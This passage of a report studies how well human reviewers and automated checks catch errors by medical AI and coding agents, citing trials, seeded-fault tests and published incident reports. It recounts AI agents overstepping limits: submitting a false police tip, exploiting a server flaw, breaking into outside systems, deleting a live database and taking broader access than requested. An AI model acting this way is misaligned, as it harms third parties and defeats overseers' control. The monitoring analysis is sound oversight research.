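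The figure that belongs in the calculation is the *miss rate given a machine error*, the share of the machine's actual errors that the reviewer lets through:

P(error gets through) = P(machine errs) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the machine erred)

A reviewer can miss the machine's errors at a much higher rate than their general error rate, because the machine's advice may mislead them and the machine may also fail on the cases that people find hard.

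Both effects appear in an experiment by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, an AI system that answers questions about skin disease and cites its sources. Each of 46 doctors answered 16 multiple-choice questions, giving 736 decisions. The doctors first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, and could change their minds. The counts in the study imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of these decisions, or 12.5%:

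| Situation | Share of doctors' answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Doctor alone, all decisions | 29% |
| Doctor alone, decisions in which CORA was wrong | 48% |
| After seeing CORA's wrong answer | 66% |

The rise from 29% to 48% came before the doctors saw any advice, so it reflects questions that were hard for both the doctors and CORA. The advice then raised the figure to 66%. An analyst who multiplied CORA's error rate by the doctors' general error rate would expect both to be wrong in about 3.7% of decisions, but CORA and the doctor's final answer were both wrong in 8.3%.

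Even if CORA's advice had never misled anyone, the doctors would still have been wrong in 48% of the cases where CORA was wrong. Reducing that figure would require doctors who know more about the difficult questions, or information that neither the doctor nor CORA had.

### Measuring the miss rate

Overall accuracy is a bad way to judge reviewers because it can differ little between someone who catches half the errors and someone who catches none. In the insurance example, someone who approved all 1,000 claims without reading them would be right 95% of the time. The reviewer who misses half the errors would be right 97.5% of the time, assuming they never rejected a good claim.

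The company can measure the miss rate directly by putting known errors among the ordinary claims. If the reviewer misses 50 of 100, the true rate is probably between 40% and 60%. The errors should be ones the AI system has made, because invented ones may be easier to spot, just as airport screeners found more projected weapons than real ones. The AI system should also present them the same way as its other results.

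Another method is to have an expert redo a random sample of approved claims without seeing the AI system's answer. This finds real errors, but it is slow. With 25 errors among 975 approved claims, a sample of 200 would contain about five. It also misses any error the expert makes too, and cases that are hard for the AI system are often hard for experts.

The results from doctors cannot simply replace such measurements. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the mammograms after the first ten, and in half the cases seen by the doctors in Pakistan who received flawed advice. A system in ordinary use may be wrong far less often, and the research on rare targets suggests that people would then miss a larger share of its errors. Doctors in a trial may also suspect that the researchers have planted mistakes, but they have no real patient to protect and cannot order another test.

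### Helping the doctor and checking the machine

Human review can help even when people overlook many of the machine's errors. CORA raised the 46 doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 doctors improving and only one doing worse. The doctors changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

This shows that CORA helped the doctors. To justify crediting the doctors as a barrier against CORA's errors, an analyst needs to know how much they improved on its answers. The doctors ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, a PFD of about 0.66. But they ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right. CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the doctors scored with its help.

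Whether such a review is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a wrong approval could kill someone and a wrong rejection only causes a short delay, catching a third of the errors may justify many unnecessary rejections. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the doctors in this experiment made the result worse. But the test favoured CORA, because a multiple-choice question leaves out much of what a doctor could learn by examining a patient.

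Other trials show a similar pattern. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases and let half of the doctors use a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In their later trial of treatment decisions, the model improved doctors' scores, though the doctors took longer. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises both trials, reports that doctors with the model still did not clearly outperform the model alone.

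Benefits are clearer where the machine helps a person search. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it. This is good evidence for using the software, but it does not show how often doctors find polyps that the software misses.

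### Judging before seeing the advice

A common proposal is for reviewers to reach their own judgement before they see the machine's, so that they have something to compare it with. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' experiment did this and still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 decisions in which they had been right and CORA wrong. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it cannot show whether answering first reduced the number of correct answers given up.

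In a 2026 trial, Everett and colleagues gave doctors the AI system's opinion either before or after they formed their own. According to *AI Consilium*, both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. This suggests that the order is not decisive for average performance, though an average can hide a difference in how well doctors resist wrong advice.

Recording the first judgement also lets a company send disagreements to a third person instead of letting the reviewer give in to the machine. In the CORA experiment, this would have flagged at least 48 of the 92 machine errors, because doctors had initially answered those cases correctly. But doctors also disagreed with CORA in 171 decisions where CORA was right, so the third person would have had to examine about 30% of all decisions. The reviewer also has to do the whole task unaided first, which removes much of the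 time saving that made the AI system attractive.

### Explanations and confidence ratings

Explanations often fail to help reviewers see where the machine went wrong. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, doctors who received systematically biased AI recommendations became less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though some of the explanations contained errors.

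The sources CORA cited sometimes helped and sometimes did harm. Before revising their answers, doctors judged whether each source supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors who found no supporting source kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions. Those who thought at least one source supported CORA kept theirs in only 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues consider the appearance of support a safety risk in itself. The numbers are small, though, and a doctor already inclined to believe CORA may have read its sources more generously, so the citations did not necessarily change the doctors' minds.

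Checking also takes effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify independently. An AI system for insurance claims would therefore help its reviewer more by showing the invoice next to the amount it extracted than by writing a persuasive explanation of the amount. The reviewer can compare the two in seconds, but the explanation may be based on the same mistake as the amount.

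A randomised trial gives some support for showing reviewers confidence ratings. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a confidence rating for each recommendation, shown as a score and a red, amber or green light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

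Three language models from different families produced the score, so the doctors received new information as well as a reminder to be careful. The trial cannot separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure, but it suggests that a warning about a particular answer can help where a general warning does not. The three models may also share ChatGPT's mistake, and the resulting green light would give the reviewer even more reason to accept the wrong answer. Before crediting reviewers as a safety barrier, a company would need to measure how often they catch errors that received a green light.

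### Training, accountability and a second reviewer

Skitka's second experiment tested several simple remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. One group was told they *could* check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and another that they *must*. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" also appeared with every instruction.

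Telling students that they had to check made no significant difference, and neither did the word on the screen. The training about specific errors reduced commission errors but had no effect on omission errors. Students who received it still followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 for those with the ordinary training.

Skitka's result shows that suitable training can reduce one form of automation bias by about a third. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias, which is correct if "prevent" means eliminate. The trial of doctors in Pakistan shows that general instruction on AI is not enough, but it had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the 20-hour course helped.

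Knowledge of the subject may matter more than knowledge of AI. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found much less automation bias among radiology residents with more training, though its simulation was small and used written cases instead of images.

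Mosier and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check more, so a company cannot expect the same effect from making people sign a form.

Holding reviewers accountable may even encourage them to agree with the machine. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Allan Tucker suggests that an expert may find it safer to agree with an AI system than to defend overruling it if something goes wrong. A company that investigates only the cases in which reviewers wrongly overruled the machine gives them a reason to approve everything.

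Adding a second reviewer did not significantly improve performance in Skitka's experiment either. Across all conditions, students missed about 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The second student also had arithmetic problems to solve, which makes this a hard test of teamwork, but reviewers in real jobs have other work too. A second reviewer who sees the same AI output can fall for the same error, so a company should test the pair before claiming more credit for it.

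### Whether reviewers lose their skill

The remedies assume that reviewers could do the work themselves. But Bainbridge's warning that automation takes away practice applies to reviewers too. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, argues that better AI can therefore weaken human oversight.

The best-known evidence from medicine is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI software for finding polyps, and the date of each examination then determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

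The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived, and in 22.4% afterward when they worked without it. This was a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer risk, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

The study was observational, and critics have offered several other explanations for the fall:

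- The patients differed. Those examined after the change were slightly younger, and more of them were men. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou considers it likely that other differences remained.
- The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.
- The workload rose. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre, points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors may find less.
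- Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Osmani suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

Polyp-detection software plausibly changes doctors' search habits. An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues found that people's eyes moved over less of the image when the software was on. A doctor who is used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less thoroughly on days without the software, even if they can still recognise every polyp.

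Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran a prospective trial in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
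|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed. The inexperienced doctors improved while they had it, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting gain. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another study of the same kind of software, by Okumura and colleagues, is also reassuring.

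The Norwegian trial is better designed to detect a loss of skill, because it followed the same doctors through all three phases. But it had no comparison group that never used AI, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the result makes a large loss less likely but is still compatible with a moderate one, from 28% to about 23%. The Polish researchers describe their study as a source of hypotheses, in a reply published with a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

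The letter distinguishes automation bias, which is deferring to a wrong suggestion in the moment, from a gradual shift of practice towards tasks the machine does not do. The shift can be harmless if doctors spend the time on something more useful, but it is dangerous if nobody can still do the work when the machine is off or wrong. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it.

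A company that wants credit for its reviewers needs two measurements. Tests without the AI system show whether reviewers can still recognise an error. Known errors placed among the system's ordinary results show how often reviewers catch an error that the system presents as correct. Reviewers who do well on the first test and badly on the second need a different way of working. If they do badly on both, they need more practice at the job itself, and the company should not count on them in the meantime.

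## Reviewing the actions of AI agents

An *AI agent* produces a series of actions, whereas a doctor who checks an AI system's diagnosis judges one answer at a time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model inside software that lets it plan a step, carry it out with a tool, observe the result and repeat. The tool may be a web browser, a database or a computer's command line. An agent can therefore delete files or send messages by mistake, and a reviewer who comes too late can only repair the damage.

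Most of the evidence on how people oversee agents comes from programming. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through the public API for Anthropic's Claude models, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use such agents. They set limits in advance, worked out plans with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. Many agents also ask for permission before individual actions.

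### Four points at which a person can step in

Each kind of oversight gives the person different information and a different amount of time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a single command. An analyst therefore has to work out the credit for each kind separately:

| Oversight | What the person sees | Time to act | Threat to independence | How to test it |
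|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One request, often without the steps before it | As long as the agent waits, but requests pile up | The agent presents the action as the right next step | Replace a request with a dangerous one |
| Approving a plan | The intended steps, without the details | Usually enough | The agent wrote the description that the person judges | Put a dangerous step in a plan |
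| Watching and interrupting | A stream of actions | Sometimes less than a second | The person relies on the agent's progress messages | Start an unannounced fault in a copy of the system |
| Checking logs afterwards | A full record, usually too long to read | Enough only if someone can still undo the harm | A filter decides what the person reads | Plant known incidents in the logs |

An agent may also try to evade or influence its reviewer, as Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*.

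### Approving each action

Anthropic designed its programming agent, Claude Code, to ask users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. The company suspects that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone cannot show this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were harmless. The relevant measure is how many dangerous requests people approve.

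Anthropic measured this with a seeded test. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would record. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. As a safety barrier they had a PFD of about 0.86, which reduces the risk by a factor of less than 1.2. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline resembles the vigilance decrement, but the testers may also have learned from dozens of harmless requests that "yes" was always the right answer.

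Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was replacing the requests with an automated check called auto mode. The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects, and developers protecting their own data may well do better. But those developers would have to catch 90% of dangerous commands to justify the usual tenfold credit, more than six times the share the testers caught.

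Many requests never reach a person at all. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and Anthropic found many rules so broad that practically any command could pass. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission requests switched off. If dangerous actions are equally common in all sessions, even a careful reviewer who misses only 10% cannot rescue the average:

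0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325

Requests that do appear may leave out what the reviewer needs to know. An agent may be allowed to read customer files and to send email, but not to email those files to a stranger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment on this problem in which 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four approval screens. The first screen showed a conventional request, and the second added the exact details of the action. The third and fourth also included the rules and the agent's earlier actions, but the third listed these actions chronologically, while the fourth linked them to their combined consequence. Because the last two screens contained the same facts, comparing them can separate the effect of organising information from that of adding more.

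### How oversight changes with experience

Users let agents act without individual approval more often as they gain experience. In a 2026 Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, new users of Claude Code approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps versus 5% for new users.

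Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures are also consistent with users becoming complacent and reacting only to obvious trouble. The reasons for interrupting do not show which explanation is right. In 32% of cases users wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. To test whether experienced users catch more of the dangerous actions, researchers would have to give new and experienced users the same seeded faults.

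Human oversight was also less common on complex tasks. On Anthropic's programming interface, some form of human oversight covered 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. An analyst who measured oversight only on simple tasks would overestimate how often people review complex ones.

### Approving a plan

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Claude Code presents a plan before it starts work, and the plan describes the whole task, so users can compare it with what they wanted. The high rejection rate suggests that users read the plans. It does not measure how many dangerous plans they approve, since a user may reject a plan merely because they prefer another approach.

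A plan also leaves out what the agent will do when a step fails. In one case at Anthropic, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped both actions. A plan to "share the report" or "set up billing access" would have looked harmless.

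People may assume that an agent will do what its plan says, as experienced developers did in research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). An analyst can consider crediting plan approval as a barrier against mistakes that are visible in the plan. Crediting it against anything else would require a separate barrier that stops the agent from departing from the plan.

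### Reviewing code that an agent wrote

Programmers often let the agent finish and then examine its code. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing a coding agent whose work could contain silent defects, which produce no obvious sign of failure. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Sometimes they misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

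Suppose an agent writes a program that calculates customers' bills correctly unless a customer has moved house during the month. A reviewer could test it on 20 customers, see 20 correct bills and approve it, reasonably believing they had been diligent. If none of the 20 had moved that month, the tests could not have revealed the fault. The reviewer would still score highly if reviews were judged by the number of tests or by a questionnaire about confidence.

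The agent's own tests are even weaker evidence. Mitchell and colleagues report that developers tend to assume code is correct once it passes its tests. But if the agent misunderstood the billing rules, it may have built the same misunderstanding into both the program and the tests. Ghanem (2026) makes this point in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* about any test suite written by the process that wrote the code. He also cites a 2023 study by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. A reviewer could restore some independence by writing a few test cases from the original requirements before looking at the agent's work.

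### Watching and interrupting

A person watching an agent, like a driver supervising an automated car, may have too little time to intervene. A command can delete a database before the person has finished reading it. Ghanem describes a public trial in 2025 in which an agent deleted a live database even though its users had declared a freeze on changes. Someone watching would probably have learned of the deletion only after it happened, but the platform recovered the data from a snapshot.

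People often watch several agents at once. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions open and checks on them when he needs to. If he checked each one every ten minutes, an agent could do the wrong thing for up to ten minutes before he noticed. The median work step in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, so the agent could complete roughly 13 steps in that time.

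Watching an agent can count as a safety barrier only against harm that develops slowly and visibly, such as wrong invoices sent one at a time. To measure the response, a company could start such a fault without warning in a copy of the system and time how long the person takes to stop the agent after the first wrong invoice. Clicking "stop" may not be enough. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists revoking the agent's credentials and restoring a safe state among the powers an overseer needs, and both take time.

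### Finding the problem afterwards

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect.

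The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic discovered its AI model's false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to report it. The barrier that worked was the police website's spam filter, which kept the tip from reaching investigators. The log review came too late to affect what happened to the tip.

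The tip was one of several incidents in a report that Anthropic published in October. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 also submitted a form several times after being told to stop before the final step, because it expected another confirmation page. Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's analysis tool, found a security flaw in the server and used it to finish the calculation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

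Earlier incidents had also gone unnoticed for months. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed another company's infrastructure. The review found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic announced the incidents on 30 July and dated the earliest to April.

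The volume of records makes quick detection difficult. By September, Anthropic had scanned 481 million transcripts and found four cases of models reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Reading them all at three minutes each would take about 24 million hours, or a year's work for 12,000 people. At this scale, software has to search the logs, and people can read only what it selects.

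A log review can count as a barrier only if it finds the agent's action while someone can still prevent the harm. A review can also reduce risk by preventing the agent from repeating the action. In LOPA, this lowers the frequency of future initiating events but leaves the operator's PFD unchanged. An agent that makes the same mistake once a week will make it about ten times in the 72 days that Anthropic took to find the false tip. If a daily review reliably found the mistake, developers could correct the fault after the first occurrence.

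### How much one reviewer can read

Suppose a company's agents make 2,000 requests in an eight-hour day, and one person must approve them all. The reviewer has about 14 seconds for each:

8 × 3,600 ÷ 2,000 = 14.4 seconds

A reviewer who receives 2,000 requests in an eight-hour shift has about 14 seconds for each. That is plenty for a command that lists the files in a folder. But if a proper review takes three minutes, the reviewer can read only 160 requests, or 8%, even without a break. If they choose these at random and catch 90% of the dangerous ones they read, they catch about 7% of all dangerous requests (0.08 × 0.9).

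The company can do much better by using a filter to choose the most suspicious 8%. Let r be the share of dangerous requests that the filter fails to pass on, and m the share that the reviewer misses among those it does pass on. The total miss rate is:

$$r + (1 - r)m$$

With r = 0.2 and m = 0.1, the result is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. The filter and the reviewer together reduce the risk by a factor of about 3.6, so they do not qualify for a tenfold credit. Even a perfect reviewer would leave the total at 0.2. The filter has to meet these limits to bring the total down to 0.1:

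| Reviewer's miss rate (m) | Highest acceptable filter miss rate (r) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0 |

Real filters face a trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. Anthropic reported that the fast first stage of its two-stage automated check missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions in a collection of 52 real cases, mostly attempts to help that went beyond what the user wanted. It also flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. If the 2,000 daily requests were nearly all harmless, this stage would flag about 170, slightly more than the reviewer could read. If the reviewer then missed 10% of the dangerous actions it flagged, the filter and reviewer together would miss about 16% of all dangerous actions (0.066 + 0.934 × 0.1).

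Anthropic instead sends the flagged actions to a slower automated stage. This reduces false alarms to 0.4%, or eight a day in the example, but raises the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. A reviewer would have ample time for eight requests, but the automated stage and the same reviewer together would miss about 25% of dangerous actions. With only 52 dangerous cases, these estimates are rough, but they show why a shorter queue does not automatically make the whole arrangement safer.

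### Who has the last word

The seeded test also allows a comparison of different ways to combine a person with an automated check. Anthropic ran its check on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw. It blocked 937 of them, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six commands that the check allowed. These counts imply the following results:

| Arrangement | Dangerous commands that get through | Share |
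|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 910 | 86% |
| Automated check alone | 116 | 11% |
| Either can block the command | 110 | 10% |
| The person can overrule the check | 916 | 87% |

Adding a person who could block further commands, but not unblock any, would have stopped six of the 116 commands that got past the check. The person's PFD behind the check was therefore about 0.95, worse than the same testers' overall PFD of 0.86. The person and the check tended to miss the same commands.

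Letting the person overrule the check would have removed almost all of its benefit. The 87% figure is probably too pessimistic for real use, because the testers saw no warning that a check had flagged the action, and a warning might have made them more careful. If people can overrule the check, its benefit depends heavily on how they respond to that warning. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude sometimes asks the user for permission to proceed, so Anthropic would need to measure how often users then approve dangerous actions.

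### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A safety argument can also include human oversight as a general assumption, without specifying a reviewer. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, or written safety argument, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model was not capable of causing severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. That would require both an understanding of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert, and tests indicated that the model lacked at least one of them.

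DeepMind argued that an AI system would need such stealth because ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, and a system under similar oversight would have to be just as skilled. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six reviewers, each working about one day a week for three months, found no formal threat model, case studies or data to support this assumption. They called the assumption an "intuitive analogy".

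The reviewers offered two counterexamples in which ordinary controls let a single bad change through, so no exceptional stealth was needed. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

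CrowdStrike is the better counterexample because Knight Capital's loss did not exceed $1 billion, the reviewers' threshold for severe financial harm. DeepMind could object that both cases were accidents, whereas its safety case concerned deliberate sabotage. But a saboteur could submit the same faulty update on purpose, and controls that missed the accident might miss the sabotage too. One or two disasters refute the claim that people under ordinary oversight *cannot* cause severe harm, which amounts to a PFD of 0, but among a vast number of software changes they do not show that oversight usually fails.

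The safety case also left out details an analyst would need before crediting human oversight. It covered "internal deployment" without explaining which teams would use the model, for what work, or who would oversee them. The reviewers could not tell whether the term included all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Without a description of the overseers, an analyst cannot check whether they are independent or have enough time and information. This criticism does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and the reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly enough for others to examine.

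### Testing reviewers with seeded faults

Ghanem proposes replacing such assumptions with measurements. A company would record how often reviewers catch seeded faults, how long they take compared with the time available, and how quickly they can stop an agent in a drill. It would also compare how often reviewers overrule the agent with how often the agent is wrong, because a reviewer who never rejects anything from an agent that makes mistakes is not checking its work.

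Reviewers of agents' actions can be tested more often than operators at a fuel depot. Suppose 2% of the 160 requests the reviewer reads each day are harmless fakes seeded as tests, similar to the rate of false weapons in airport luggage. At about three tests a day, the 29 tests without a miss that support a PFD of 0.1 would take about ten working days, compared with almost six years at the depot.

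The tests also have to keep dangerous requests rare. In the experiment for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 7 of the 18 actions went beyond what the task required. Including that many is sensible for comparing permission systems with few participants. But because of the rare-target effect, a company should not use a catch rate from such an experiment to set the PFD for a reviewer who sees one dangerous action a month.

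Ghanem measures independence by dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the agent's errors by their miss rate on errors from another source. A result of 1 means the reviewer is no worse at catching the agent's errors than errors from the other source. The insurance reviewer who missed 10% of errors when working alone and 50% when the AI system presented them would score about 5. The same kind of ratio for Anthropic's testers and its automated check is 0.95 ÷ 0.86, or about 1.1. That ratio looks good only because the testers missed so much overall. Someone who misses 86% of all dangers cannot score above 1.16, so a company needs the miss rate as well as the ratio.

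Ghanem also predicts that, when agents make many requests, checking a sample of a restricted agent's actions will catch more problems than asking a person to approve each one. The available figures support this prediction only narrowly. The reviewer who reads a random 8% of requests catches about 7% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% overall but only about 5% after 50 requests, and someone with 2,000 requests a day spends most of the day past that point. Sampling finds problems after the agent has acted, so it makes sense only for actions that the company can undo. Ghanem sets a similar condition for his proposal and calls reversibility the most important criterion for deciding how freely an agent may act.

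### A few well-chosen checkpoints

The case for human review is strongest where the reviewer has information that the automated check lacks. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its automated check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change may not want it to overwrite the project's shared history. Only the user knows what they meant, and they can easily answer a direct question about the shared history.

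*Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes a system for people working alongside agents, limits such questions to actions that are irreversible or potentially harmful. The agent may type an ordinary search query without asking but needs approval to type sensitive information into a website. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that companies decide in advance how to oversee money transfers, deletions, changes to permissions, messages to outsiders and actions involving passwords. If only 20 of the 2,000 daily requests fell into these groups, a reviewer could spend three minutes on each and finish in an hour.

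The capacity formula still applies, because something has to select those 20. In Magentic-UI, a language model determines whether an action needs approval, so the person never sees a dangerous action that the model classifies as routine. A fixed rule that stops every money transfer is easier to test, but it also stops harmless transfers.

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) recommend automating low-risk actions, asking a person to confirm medium-risk ones and requiring independent verification of high-risk ones. They warn that reviewers who lack the time, evidence or authority to intervene provide oversight in name only. To verify a large payment independently, a second person could check the account number in the agent's request against the supplier's contract. This could catch a wrong number even if the agent's explanation for it was convincing.

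Companies can also give reviewers more time by making actions reversible. If deleted files remain recoverable for 30 days, someone who checks the deletions every week has about four chances to restore them. A review as slow as the one that found the false police tip would still come too late. Programmers already use this principle when they have an agent work on a separate copy of the code and submit its changes for approval. A mistake does no harm to the main version before approval, and the team can usually reverse the change afterward.

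### Restricted permissions and automated checks

For many actions, removing the possibility of harm is safer than requiring a person's approval. An agent with read-only access cannot delete a database, even if its reviewer is tired. After the database deletion in 2025, the company behind the agent automatically separated test data from live data and added a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

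Restrictions can fail too. In the incidents Anthropic announced in July, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test to the real internet. An untested restriction deserves no more credit than an untested reviewer. Engineers could easily test the internet restriction by trying to reach an outside website from the same environment before each run.

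Automated checks do not get tired, and the catch rate of Anthropic's check stayed the same regardless of session length. But its miss rate of 11% on the seeded commands is slightly too high for a tenfold credit. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check with invented scenarios, and Anthropic's improvements then reduced the miss rate on those scenarios from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% figure does not apply to real use. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that newer blocking tools stopped every case in the October report, but this result shows only that the tools work on incidents Anthropic already knew about.

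An automated check may also share the agent's blind spots, especially if both use similar models. Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues, who found that different language models make more similar errors as they become more capable. Conventional software with fixed rules is more independent, but it covers only the problems its designers thought of.

Suppose an agent tries to delete important data ten times a year, and an automated check misses 11% of these attempts. That leaves 1.1 deletions a year. A human reviewer who misses 95% of the attempts that get past the check would reduce this to about 1.05. If the company instead kept a separate backup that failed to restore the data once in 100 attempts, it would permanently lose data about 0.011 times a year, or once in 90 years. The backup protects better against deletions, but it would not help if an agent published confidential data, because nobody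 can reliably take back what others have already copied.

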